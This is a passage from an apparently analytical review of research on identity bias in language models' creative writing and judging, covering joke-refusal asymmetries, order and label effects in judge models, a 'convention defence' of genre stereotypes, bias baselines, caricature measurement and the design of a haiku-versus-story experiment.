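Rap lyrics are an obvious place to look for a genre effect because rap has close ties to Black Americans and their dialect, but the available evidence is indirect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) took 10,000 samples of African American Language from C4, a large collection of web pages for training models, and compared their vocabulary with that of rap lyrics. Many of the documents shared a substantial share of their words with the lyrics. If a model's training examples of the dialect came mostly from lyrics, it might write something like rap whenever a user asked for the dialect. But the overlap doesn't show that the documents were lyrics, because rappers share a vocabulary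 with other speakers, and any two English texts have many words in common.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect relied on stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a more positive tone than human writers used. This resembles the flattering stereotypes in older models' descriptions of people. The positive tone may not carry over to lyrics, since a blues song is supposed to be sad.

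Programs that generate whole songs sometimes fail to follow a regional tradition. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) reports that for five of six regional genres, the music generator Mureka produced music closer to pop and rock than to real examples of the genre. Suno, another generator, did the same for opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry. These results concern the sound of the songs, not the lyrics or the people they describe.

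### Jokes

The evidence on humour is better because researchers have swapped identities while keeping the rest of a request fixed. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 requests for a joke by one kind of person about another. Some were harmless, and others asked for a joke attacking someone's intelligence or appearance. They covered 33 identities and recorded how often five models refused.

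Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than jokes by poor people about wealthy people. The difference was 58.8 points for GPT-4o but only 3.8 for Grok 4. GPT-4o also refused men's jokes about women 25 points more often than women's jokes about men. These pairs had the largest differences in their categories, so a typical pair would show a smaller difference.

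Swapping two identities changes both the joker and the target, so the researchers also sent requests that named only a target. If R(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B with no joker named, then

speaker effect S(A→B) = R(A→B) − R(B)

The total difference between the two directions therefore has two parts:

R(A→B) − R(B→A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [S(A→B) − S(B→A)]

If a model refused 70% of jokes about poor people and 20% of jokes about wealthy people, regardless of who was telling them, the difference between the two directions would be 50 points even though both speaker effects were zero. The largest positive speaker effect that Kim and colleagues highlight is 20 points, for straight people joking about bisexual people. Most of the very large differences therefore probably arise because models refuse jokes about certain targets more often, rather than jokes from certain speakers.

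A second experiment gives cleaner evidence of how the joke-teller's identity affects models' judgments. Kim and colleagues took 400 jokes that didn't mention identity, placed each in a conversation between two people, and asked five models whether the speaker's intent was malicious (+1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). In all five, the average rating was 0.13 to 0.47 higher when the speaker was white and the listener black than when the roles were reversed. A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to moving 13 jokes in every 100 from "uncertain" to "malicious". The jokes were identical, so the difference must have come from the identities.

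That experiment is about interpreting jokes, and neither experiment measures which stereotypes appear in jokes that models write. A 2025 study by Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni did examine who appears in humorous output, but in images rather than text. PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* reports that research assistants asked ChatGPT for pictures of everyday activities and then told it to make each one "funnier". Across 600 images, older people, heavier people and people with visual impairments became more common, while racial and gender minorities became less common.

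Saumure suggests that developers correct for bias about race and gender more than for bias about age or weight. That might explain why the funnier images didn't mock racial minorities, but it doesn't obviously explain why the images left them out. Women appeared in only about 10% of the original images, so their share couldn't fall much. The changes seemed to come mainly from the image generator DALL-E rather than the language model that wrote its instructions, so the result is weak evidence about written jokes.

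### How a judge model chooses

A judge model processes its whole prompt, including the rubric and the numbered texts, as one document. It then calculates a probability for each possible answer and outputs the number of the text it selects. Any part of the prompt, not just the rubric, can change those probabilities.

The order in which two haiku appear can matter as much as their quality in deciding which one wins. For example, suppose that appearing first multiplies a haiku's odds of winning by 4, and appearing second divides them by 4.

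| Odds without an order effect | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (equally good) | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 (much better) | 97% | 69% | 83% |

The order changes the result by 60 points when the poems are equally good but by only 28 when one is much better. Testing both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't fully restore the underlying preference. The better poem wins 83% of the time on average instead of 90%.

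#### Preferences without a right answer

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (October 2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues measured order bias in choices with no correct answer. They had five models choose between two baby names, fictional cities or numbers, testing each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, while the other models did so 51% to 57% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time, so a model that shows little order bias with one kind of item may show a lot with another.

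Small changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers asked which item a model would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. That effect makes some sense, but they found no obvious reason for many of the others.

The names also affected the choices. In four of the five models, a name that began with a vowel beat one that began with a consonant about three-quarters of the time. The researchers didn't test names as author labels, but a similar preference there could easily look like ethnic bias. If a model judging poems favoured initial vowels, an experiment with one name per group might find a preference for Asian authors when it compared Aiko with Hannah, and for white authors when it compared Emily with Wei.

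#### Style and leaked identity

Style can influence a judge even when it is irrelevant to the rubric. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the presentation of answers to factual and reasoning questions without changing their content. Their seven cues included extra length, a more scholarly tone, invented approval from other reviewers and a note about the author's social identity. All seven could change the scores, and negative cues tended to have larger effects than positive ones.

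The researchers then looked for a pattern in three models' internal activity that separated biased judgements from ordinary ones. Adding the pattern reproduced the bias in answers without a cue, and subtracting it restored the original scores. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the biases have a consistent internal cause. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers derived the pattern only from answers whose scores had changed by at least two points out of ten. Their example of a negative social identity is "an extremist", so the results also provide little evidence about ethnicity.

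Removing an author's name may not hide who the author is. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, without the artists' names. They could identify the artist from the model's internal activity, and information about the artist reached the part of the model that produces the audio. But recognising one artist's favourite phrases is different from recognising an ethnic group, and ACE-Step makes music rather than judging it.

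### Changing only the author

Mirza and colleagues changed the author label on practical answers. Haverals and Martin (2025) did the same with literary writing in *The human-authorship halo*. They used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles, including a sonnet, a dream and Cockney. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. People and 13 models then chose the version that better matched the style. They saw the versions with no labels, with correct labels, or with the "human" and "AI" labels swapped.

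| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. The first set of labels named Queneau, so some of the effect could have come from his fame, but the models behaved much the same when the labels were just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The experiment shows that a label can strongly affect a judge when two texts are about equally good. An ethnic label may not have an effect of similar size, because a model's training data may contain many complaints about AI writing and very few about the writing of, say, Korean poets.

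Evidence that models favor prestigious authors when reviewing papers is mixed. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a study in which models rated more than 1,000 economics papers and gave higher ratings when they saw the names of leading male authors and elite institutions. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.44 with high-prestige authors, 7.38 with low-prestige authors and 7.43 with no authors listed. The differences were equally small for Pixtral-Large.

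Written scores can also hide small preferences. *Prestige over merit* cites research in which biases that were faint in the written scores reappeared in the probabilities the model assigned to each possible score. For example, a model might give one paper a 60% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6. For another paper, it might give a 60% chance of a 7, a 10% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.2 and 6.8. If it had to choose between them, the model might consistently prefer the first.

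#### Chen and Sergey

The most recent experiment, Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), includes an ethnic cue. Popov had three current models rate four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename (for example, "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Sergey"). He collected 152 ratings for each combination. The table shows the average score for "Chen" minus the average for "Sergey".

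| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Economics exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Extract from a popular book | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The averages are close to zero, but some individual differences are not. The experiment can't establish that genre explains Gemini's apparent preference for Chen as an economist and Sergey as a popular author. It has only one document of each kind and one name for each group, and the documents also differ in length and topic. In a second study, Popov used 90 model-written texts in three genres and again found label effects that depended on the text.

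Popov's margin of error for Gemini's average is about 0.03 for these four documents alone. It grows to about 0.4 if we treat them as a sample of documents in general, because the effect differs so much from one to the next. If the effect varied as much across haiku, a researcher running a similar test would need more than 90 of them to reduce the margin to 0.05, and collecting more ratings of the same few poems would hardly help.

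## Telling genre convention apart from bias

A genre effect isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who asks for a haiku presumably wants it to read like one, and nobody is surprised to find soldiers in a war story. A defender of the models could argue as follows:

1. Genres have conventions.
2. A competent writer follows the conventions of the genre.
3. Some of those conventions concern identity.
4. Identity-laden content in a model's writing therefore shows competence, not bias.

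This convention defence explains some of the results, but fewer than it might seem to.

### Where the defence fails

Genres do have conventions. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) documents formal characteristics of literary fiction and of genre fiction (popular categories such as romance and science fiction). It also finds that an author's gender affects where the boundary between them falls. A book's label can therefore reflect its author's gender as well as its form, and a model that learns from such labels could learn to associate genre with both.

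One way to check whether a genre requires a particular identity is to change the identity and see whether the text still fits the genre. Haiku conventionally include a season word, but a haiku is still a haiku if its author isn't Asian. A coming-out story, however, needs a character who comes out, so a model that gives it a gay protagonist is following the request. Most of the genres that researchers have tested, such as bedtime stories, biographies and budgets, don't require a particular identity.

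Competent writers also break conventions, and the conventions depend on the reader. A writer of South Asian origin interviewed for *Fabula* says that American readers expect a more minimal style than South Asian readers do. A model that used the American style for everyone would seem competent to some readers and clumsy to others.

A genre convention that includes a character's identity can still be a stereotype. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed et al., 2020) studied about 30,000 tropes, or recurring story elements, from the fan-edited website TV Tropes. The site listed 108 male examples of the "evil genius" and only 15 female ones, although the role doesn't require a man. Sports, war and science fiction relied more on male-dominated tropes, while romance, horror and musicals relied more on female-dominated ones. The female-dominated tropes covered fewer topics,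 often appearance or motherhood.

Fans choose what to record on TV Tropes, and the contributors who gave their age and gender were mostly young and male, so the exact figures may not hold for fiction in general. But *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) also finds that male and female characters fill significantly different roles, although both lean toward the hero. A model that followed the conventions of human fiction exactly could therefore still reproduce its stereotypes.

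A model also differs from a single writer because it writes millions of texts. If 1,000 novelists each invented an evil genius and together matched the proportions on TV Tropes, about 120 of the villains would be women. If a model wrote those stories and always made the most common choice, none would be. Each story would still follow genre convention, so someone who read only one would have no reason to object to it.

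A text can be a competent example of its genre and also part of a biased pattern, so the defence's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

### Erasure is a harm too

The defender's better reply is that removing identity from writing also does harm. When a writer in *Fabula* asked for a Muslim character, the result avoided stereotypes but included nothing of Muslim life beyond a generic Muslim name. Finkley and colleagues similarly criticize animal stories in which models use "she" so rarely that female characters almost disappear.

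Treating every difference as a mistake can also produce absurd results that are no better than stereotypes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and cites the racially diverse Nazis that Gemini produced in 2024.

This reply justifies some cultural content but not all of it. Lanterns make sense in a haiku about a festival in Kyoto, but less so in one about stars. A reader might also expect variety across 100 haiku by Japanese poets, with some temples but also some commuter trains and convenience stores.

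### Four baselines

Before calling a difference a bias, researchers need a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a model makes 30% of its fictional surgeons women. Whether that is too few or too many depends on the baseline (all the numbers here are invented):

| Baseline | Women among surgeons | Verdict on the model's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too low |
| Population shares | 25% | 5 points too high |
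| Human writing in the same genre | 15% | 15 points too high |
| People's judgements of harm | No fixed share | Depends on whether people find the pattern harmful |

Equal shares are simple and require no data. They work well for a talking bear, whose gender the prompt leaves open, but less well when there are many groups. For example, equal shares for three genders would make a third of all surgeons non-binary, which few people would consider a neutral baseline.

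Using population shares as a benchmark for bias requires choosing a population. A story set in a hospital in 1920 should probably not match today's employment figures. Readers also accept that fiction departs from real frequencies, as detective stories do with murder. Rettberg and Wigers add that a language model represents the text it learned from rather than the world, so there is little reason to expect its output to match the population. This explains why a mismatch occurs but doesn't make it acceptable.

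Human writing is the most relevant baseline for the convention defence because it shows what the conventions are, but a model that reproduces existing stereotypes will show no bias when measured against it. On TV Tropes, for example, where fans describe films and books, only 32% of the gendered words are female. In the children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues collected, the figure for GPT-4o was about 28%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of text differ, but it suggests that GPT-4o could look almost unbiased compared with human writing and still be 22 points below an even split.

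Judgements of harm address what people care about, but they don't determine how many surgeons should be women. They also depend on who is judging. About 90% of the British raters in *StereoTales* were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country because opposing views of the same stereotype would have made the averages hard to interpret.

Experiments alone can't settle which of these baselines to use, because the choice depends partly on values. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tasks, which concern the world as it is, from normative tasks, which concern the world as it should be. They call a third type correlation tasks, where the task doesn't specify which of the two the output should reflect. Most requests for stories are of this type. Researchers can still state which question they are asking. Human writing is the right baseline for testing whether a model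 exaggerates a stereotype, but it can't show whether the stereotype was acceptable to begin with.

### What the models add to human writing

If people and models respond to the same prompt, it is possible to split a model's gap into two parts:

model's gap = gap in human writing + gap the model adds

The animal stories allow this for the prompt in which the animal goes to a river. People made 39.8% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine, against 31.6% and 2.8% for the models. The size of the added part depends heavily on how one measures the gap:

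| Measure | People | Models | Added by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine minus feminine, as a share of all animals | 26.4 points | 28.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Masculine share above 50%, among animals with a gender | 24.8 points | 41.9 points | 17.1 points |
| Masculine animals for each feminine one | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.8 times as many |

By the first measure, the models added only 8% of their gap, and the margin of error (about 4 points either way) includes zero. By the second, they added 41%, with a margin of about 3 points.

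The first measure is misleading here. A model that made 26.4% of the animals masculine and none feminine would have the same gap as people, so it would seem to add nothing to the human bias even though it had eliminated female characters. The other two measures avoid this problem, but they ignore animals without a gender, which are most of the models' animals. The models probably inherited, or at least share, a human preference for male animals, and made female ones much rarer.

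"Inherited" may be too strong a word because the human stories came from an online survey, not from the models' training text. The instructions for people and models also differed slightly. People read that the study was about "predictive tendencies", a description meant to keep them from thinking about gender.

A genre effect can be split the same way. Suppose the gap between two groups is 20 points in human romances and 5 in human news reports, and 28 and 7 in a model's versions. The model's genre effect is 28 − 7 = 21 points. Human writing has a genre effect of 20 − 5 = 15 points, so the model adds 6. If the model were only following conventions, its gaps would match the human gaps in both genres. Testing this requires human texts in both genres, which the animal study doesn't have.

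### Realistic and harmful at once

A true association can still be harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues treated truth and harm as separate questions, and also asked their raters whether each association is common in real life. On the project's website, they give the example of low income and little education. Even if the two often go together in reality, a model that keeps making poor characters uneducated can reinforce contempt for poor people.

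Part of the problem is that a group average is a poor guide to any individual. Suppose 40% of poor people and 20% of everyone else left school early. Poor people would be twice as likely to have left early, but most would still have finished school. A writer has to decide whether a particular poor character left early. If a model always uses the answer that is more common among poor people than among others, all of its poor characters will have left school early.

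A set of true statements can also be biased in what it leaves out. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), the researchers asked ChatGPT to list characteristics that American culture associates with various groups. Its words about competence were about equally positive for engineers and musicians, but it listed more of them for engineers. In general, the positivity of the words explained only about 6% of the variation in how often competence came up. A test that checked only whether a model called both groups competent would have missed this difference.

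Nicolas and Caliskan found a similar pattern for warmth in women and men, but that example is less convincing because they used lists of traits rather than biographies. The difference in how positive the words were also only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), which doesn't show that there was no difference. Still, a biography could praise a woman's kindness for three paragraphs and mention her research in one, even if every sentence were true.

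### Measuring caricature

A poem can reflect the poet's background without reducing the poet to it. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to measure the difference. They define a caricature as a text that exaggerates what sets a group apart, at the expense of the topic. Their method compares three sets of texts from the same model:

- texts with a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person's forum post about computers
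- texts with only the topic, in which the writer is just "a person"
- texts with only the persona, in which the prompt gives no topic

The first step is to train a program, called a classifier, to distinguish the texts with a persona from those with only the topic. If the classifier does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and there can be no caricature.

The second step measures exaggeration. The researchers find words that are typical of the persona-only texts and words that are typical of the topic-only texts. They average the embeddings of each set of words and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction running from the topic to the persona. The cosine similarity between a text and this direction gives the text's position on the scale. Then

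exaggeration = (position of the text − position of topic-only texts) ÷ (position of persona-only texts − position of topic-only texts)

If the positions are 0.10 for the text, −0.20 for topic-only texts and 0.40 for persona-only texts (invented numbers), the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the text resembles an ordinary post about the topic, and a score of 1 means it resembles a text only about the persona.

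Cheng and colleagues applied this to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In forum posts, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. So if a study comparing genres uses one-word themes for haiku and detailed scenarios for stories, the haiku could be more caricatured because their prompts are vaguer.

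The method can test the convention defence because all three sets of texts share the same setting, such as an online forum. A researcher could replace that setting with a genre, so that all three sets were haiku. Short lines and season words would then appear in every set and wouldn't count as exaggeration, while lanterns that appeared mainly in the "Asian" haiku would. However, the measure would miss a stereotype that came with the genre itself. If the model put temples in every poem it was told to write as a haiku, the topic-only haiku would contain them too, so they wouldn't count as exaggeration.

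The test can also miss ordinary stereotypes. The posts GPT-4 wrote as women scored low even though they contained gender stereotypes. For example, when the prompt gave no topic, one woman enthusiastically reviewed a vacuum cleaner. The results are old, too. *Shachi* (2025) reproduced the test with GPT-3.5, so neither study shows how much current models caricature people.

### When to treat groups differently

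Wang and colleagues test whether models can identify when a difference between groups is relevant, an ability they call difference awareness. In one of their questions, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must choose whether the store may forbid a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

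Their test contains eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. There are two scores:

difference awareness = correct choices of a group ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct choices of a group ÷ (correct choices of a group + choices of a group where there is no relevant difference)

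Suppose a model chooses the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where there is a difference, and wrongly chooses a group in 300 of the 1,000 where there isn't. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 900, or about 0.67. A model that always treated groups identically would score 0 for difference awareness.

That model would do very well on most older tests. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 reward treating groups identically. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two popular benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new test. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness, and led some to change a correct answer about which groups are overrepresented in an occupation to an incorrect one.

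Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also nearly always beat a prompt that just defined the two principles, so the gain didn't come only from telling the models that different treatment can be fair.

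The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the researchers corrected a model's first decision, its final answer sometimes didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Some of the answers counted as correct are also controversial, such as the one on whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black university teachers.

Neither study tests fiction. Wang and colleagues left out correlation tasks because there is no agreed correct answer to questions such as what job a character should have. For such tasks, they suggest involving the user. Google Translate, for example, offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. A model could similarly offer two versions of a story, or ask whether a poet's background should matter. This would be useful to someone writing one story, but repeating it for 50 stories would be tedious.

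### A test of the convention defence

A good experiment would start by defining what counts as bias, so that people who disagree with the definition know what they are disagreeing with. *Once Upon a Bias* uses the principle that when a prompt says nothing about a child's interests, changing the child's gender shouldn't systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories.

The next step is to cross every identity with every genre, theme and phrasing, so that each combination occurs equally often. The bedtime story study crossed its factors in this way, which gave 67,200 planned stories. Its test of whether the storyteller's gender mattered used only sets in which all four combinations of storyteller and child had valid stories. A test of genre could follow the same rule, so that refusals in one genre don't distort the comparison.

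#### Phrasing and format

Superficial changes to a prompt can have large effects on fairness scores. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same fairness questions in 22 formats. The formats differed in how they labelled the options and in whether the answer came before or after the explanation. For a typical model and topic, format accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on which score was used.

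The baseline for those percentages is about 19%, which is what random noise alone would account for with 22 formats and five runs of each. Some of the largest ratios come from dividing by numbers close to zero. One model's bias score for physical appearance was reported as 57 times as large in one format as in another, but the two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change of 0.12 is still large enough to mistake for a genre effect, although multiple-choice formats may matter more than the wording of a story request.

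#### The interaction term

The analysis should include a term for the interaction between identity and genre:

P(trait) = a + b × identity + c × genre + d × identity × genre

Here identity is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and genre is 1 for stories and 0 for biographies. In the earlier invented example, 12% of group A's characters and 10% of group B's were musical in biographies, compared with 30% and 10% in stories. These figures give a = 10, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 18 percentage points, where d is the genre effect. Leaving out the d term, as Lee and colleagues did in the regression for their 13 formats, means assuming that d is zero. The full model also needs terms for theme and phrasing, because texts about the same theme tend to resemble one another.

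#### Judges and rubrics

If a model judges the texts, it shouldn't know which identity goes with which text. The researchers could remove any words that give the identity away, then check whether people or another model can still guess it. They should also show the judge the texts in every order.

Researchers can use the rubric to test the convention defence directly. In *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures*, the judge that favoured the "Asian" haiku was Mixtral, which favoured the black identity most over all 12 tasks. A general preference for Asian writers therefore can't explain the haiku result. It could be due to chance, a reward for following haiku conventions, or an association between haiku and Asia.

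Researchers could distinguish the last two by running the judge with and without the rubric's items on traditional structure and season words. If the "Asian" haiku won 45% of the time with those items and 33% without them, the conventions would explain the preference. If they won 45% both times, the cause would probably be something else. But a judge may reward season words even when the rubric doesn't mention them, so it would be worth repeating the test with haiku that all have a season word and the same number of syllables.

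#### How many themes?

A study with many genres and identities also has to correct for the number of comparisons. *Once Upon a Bias* uses the Holm method, which ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. With 36 comparisons (12 genres × three identities), the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014, the next below 0.05 ÷ 35, and so on until one fails. That result and all later ones don't count as significant.

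The remaining question is how many themes to use. Suppose a judge with no preference would choose the "Asian" haiku 33% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a true rate of 43%. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The number of comparisons required is

n = [1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67) + 0.84 × √(0.43 × 0.57)]² ÷ (0.43 − 0.33)² ≈ 180

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The original experiment, with 30 themes, had only about a 20% chance of detecting such a preference.

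The 180 comparisons have to be independent. Six phrasings for each of 30 themes would also give 180 comparisons, but a poem that wins with one phrasing will often win with another. If the correlation between phrasings of the same theme were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 180 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 51, independent comparisons.

Showing a genre effect takes more themes, because both genres' rates are uncertain:

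| What the researchers want to detect | One comparison | Strictest threshold for 36 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 43% instead of 33% in one genre | 180 | 370 |
| 43% in one genre and 33% in another | 370 in each genre | 770 in each genre |

Researchers can avoid the larger numbers by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as haiku against very short stories for the "Asian" prompt. With 370 themes, three identities, two genres and three phrasings, the experiment would need 6,660 texts, about a tenth of the number planned for *Once Upon a Bias*.
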